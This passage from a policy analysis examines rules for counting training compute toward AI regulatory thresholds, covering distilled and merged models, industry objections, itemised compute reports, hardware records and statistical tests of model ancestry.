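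The narrow count treats the two students like ordinary small models, although distillation experiments suggest the students may be considerably better. Counting everything upstream catches both students but requires the teacher's figure, while the inheritance rule requires only a yes-or-no answer from the regulator.

For the model built on open weights, the narrow count is the most accurate. The model's weights result from 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, and getting most of that training for free doesn't change the model's abilities.

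The best rule for a threshold on models is therefore probably a mixture. It would add up the compute from every training run behind the weights, counting each run once, and the compute used to generate data for the model. A student would also count as over the threshold if its teacher did and it learned from more than some minimum amount of the teacher's output. This rule would cover the two students and the model built on open weights, but not the merge. It would also cover some harmless models, which is acceptable if their developers can avoid the heavier duties by showing test results. A company rule could supplement it, mainly to cover teachers that the company never releases.

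### What industry says about the count

Some companies object that even part of this is impractical. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* responds to the AI Office's draft guidelines of April 2025. Microsoft's German subsidiary submitted this response to the German economy ministry that June, according to a German lobbying-register entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025).

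*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* asks the Commission to drop the requirement to track compute used to generate synthetic data. It argues that developers are unlikely to include a whole generated dataset in the final training mix, and that they can't isolate the compute behind the parts they do include.

A developer can often tell whether a model is over a legal threshold without tracing exactly how much generated text went into it. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters writes 5 trillion tokens, which takes 7 × 10²³ FLOP, and the developer doesn't know whether a tenth of them or all of them were used to train a new model. If the new model's own training took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its total is between 8.07 × 10²⁴ and 8.7 × 10²⁴, which is under the European threshold either way. If its own training took 9.6 × 10²⁴, the total is between 9.67 × 10²⁴ and 1.03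 × 10²⁵, and whether it crosses the threshold depends on how many of the tokens were used.

Even then, the Commission's rule removes some of the difficulty. Discarded samples count too, so the developer needs to know only how much text it generated for the model, not which samples it kept. The draft allowed reasonable estimates when exact figures weren't available, and the final guidelines accept an error of 30%. The objection remains strongest for a company that draws on one large pool of generated text for many models, because it would still have to divide the compute among those models or count it more than once.

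The statement also opposes adding a base model's compute to the compute used to modify it. Under the draft code of practice that accompanied the guidelines, providers would give their compute figures to the authorities but not to companies that build on their models, so those companies might not know the base model's compute. If the base model were just below the threshold, a small firm could also become a provider with systemic-risk duties by making a tiny change, so firms might avoid minor safety improvements. The Commission dropped this rule from the final guidelines but kept the count for private synthetic data.

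The statement instead favours an optional test based on capabilities, and cites the "safely derived models" in the third draft of the code. Under that draft, if a parent model has completed the full risk process, a model distilled or fine-tuned from it needn't repeat the process, provided that the new model scores no higher than its parent on general benchmarks and no new risks are foreseeable. Microsoft's German subsidiary wanted the condition on scores to apply to most categories of benchmark, not to every benchmark. Either version saves a lot of repeated work, but a model can score lower than its parent on general benchmarks and still be better at one dangerous task.

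BSA (2025), the Business Software Alliance, objected more broadly that a rigid compute threshold creates legal uncertainty and may identify the wrong companies.

### What a threshold can do

Some critics think compute thresholds are a mistake, however carefully the compute is counted. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She also thinks people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

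Heim and Koessler reply that her criticism overlooks that they would use thresholds only to pick out models for a closer look. The safety measures a model needs would then depend on tests of the model itself. A developer could drop early precautions if the tests showed they were unnecessary.

They also propose that cruder measures should trigger cheaper and less definitive duties. This general principle helps in choosing a counting rule. If crossing a threshold means only notifying a regulator and running some tests, wrongly including a weak student model does little harm. If it means years of audits, the count has to be much more accurate.

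Developments since 2024 have strengthened Hooker's case. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many larger models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Epoch AI says that pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when legislators drafted the EU Act, and that the simple link between training compute and capability has been breaking down since. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that scaling up pre-training had made the field relatively transparent and predictable, because regulators could see who was buying the scarce chips and roughly forecast the result. Regulators can't do either well when a student model is trained with little compute from an unknown teacher.

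Fixed thresholds will also cover more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. A broad counting rule would multiply these numbers. If each of the 165 models had three students that inherited its status, a European regulator would have to deal with 660 models.

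Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on Hooker's essay, suggests dynamic thresholds, which change over time, and clearer definitions of how to count FLOP. A law could, for example, set its threshold at a tenth of the largest training run so far. It would need to use the same counting rule for that run and for the model being tested. If the largest model's total includes the compute for its teacher and its discarded branches, the threshold rises, and an ordinary model of a given size becomes less likely to reach it.

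### Reports and accounts

Whichever rule a law adopts, the first evidence will be the developer's own report. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists what companies could disclose before a large run, including its expected dates and compute in FLOP, a description of the pre-training data, and the capabilities they expect. A useful report on a merged or distilled model would also need to identify its parent models.

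An itemised report would be better than a single total, because regulators could then apply any rule they liked. For the student of the company's own teacher, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own training | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Cloud provider, from records of chip use |
| Generating data | 8 × 10²³ FLOP for 1 trillion tokens | Cloud provider, from the same records |
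| Starting weights | None | Anyone with the weights of possible parents |
| Teacher | Name of the model | Regulator, from the teacher's own report |
| Discarded runs | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Auditor with access to internal records |

The narrow count is the first entry, and adding the second gives 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding the discarded runs and the teacher's training compute, which has to be looked up, gives an upstream total of 2.29 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator applying the inheritance rule needs only the teacher's name.

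Companies' reports are comparable only if they all fill in the entries the same way. CSET wants standards bodies such as NIST, ISO and IEEE to work with large companies on a standard for compute accounting. It also suggests that cloud providers could issue usage reports in a common format, which would help companies that train their models with several providers. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that, without common definitions, neighbouring states will reach different answers from similar laws, and companies will choose whichever methods keep their models just below the threshold.

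A rule based on a company's spending is easier to check, because auditors already examine company accounts. They would still have to decide which salaries, chips and experiments count as research on advanced general-purpose AI.

### Hardware records

Cloud providers' records of chip use can be used to check the developer's figures. Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and the developer uses 40% of it. The student's own training should then take about 1.25 million chip hours. If the records show 8 million, the developer has to explain the rest, which may have gone to training an undeclared teacher or just to serving customers.

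Hardware records are more conclusive when they rule something out. A company with access to only 2 million of those chip hours could have performed at most 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at peak speed, so it can't have trained a model above the European threshold in that time. But it might still have made one by merging downloaded models. The records also don't cover a teacher model that ran on someone else's chips, and companies that own their data centres have no outside provider to ask for records.

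Even perfect records would cover only the computation performed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation and the reuse of existing models among the threats to compute-based rules, because both let developers reach comparable capabilities with much less compute.

### Testing whether two models are related

If a developer doesn't name a model's parents, an outsider can look for signs of them in the model. The best evidence is in the weights, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. For two models with the same architecture, a tester compares each neuron in a layer of model A with the neuron in the same position in model B, then adds up the similarities to get a score S. The tester then shuffles B's neurons many times and recalculates S after each shuffle.

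If the models started from independent random weights, B's original order should match A no better than a shuffled one does. If one model descends from the other, or they share an ancestor, most of their neurons still line up and S is much higher than the shuffled scores. The usual measure of the evidence is

p = (1 + number of shuffles scoring at least S) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If none of 9,999 shuffles reaches S, then p = 1/10,000. Two independent models would give a p-value this low at most once in 10,000 tests, assuming that training treats all the neurons in a layer alike.

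A regulator who tests a new model against many others needs a stricter standard. With 200 candidates, keeping the chance of any false alarm below 1% requires a p-value of at most 0.01/200, or 1/20,000, for each comparison. That takes at least 19,999 shuffles per comparison.

A positive result shows that two models are related, but not how they are related or how much compute either used. They could be parent and child, or two fine-tuned copies of the same base. The result is still useful for merged models, because simply adding the parents' totals gives the wrong figure if they share an undeclared ancestor.

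The test can't identify the teacher of a student that started from fresh weights, since there is no reason to expect their neurons to match. An outsider has to compare the models' answers instead, for example by checking whether the student makes the same unusual mistakes as the suspected teacher. This evidence is weaker, because two models may also give similar answers if they trained on the same web pages or both learned from a third model.

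False alarms are also a bigger problem with weaker tests. Suppose, using invented rates, that a test of answers detects a real teacher 80% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. If a regulator checks a student against 200 models, one of which was its teacher, the test will flag about two unrelated models on average and will probably flag the teacher. A flagged model would then be the teacher less than a third of the time.

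An ancestry test's error rates on one collection of models may not apply to another. Researchers can measure them most easily on open models whose ancestry is public and whose developers weren't trying to hide anything. Long further training, pruning and repeated merging can all weaken the traces of a parent model, and a developer who wants to conceal a parent can weaken them further. A regulator should therefore treat a positive result as a reason to demand the training records, but shouldn't accept a negative result as proof that a model has no undeclared parents.
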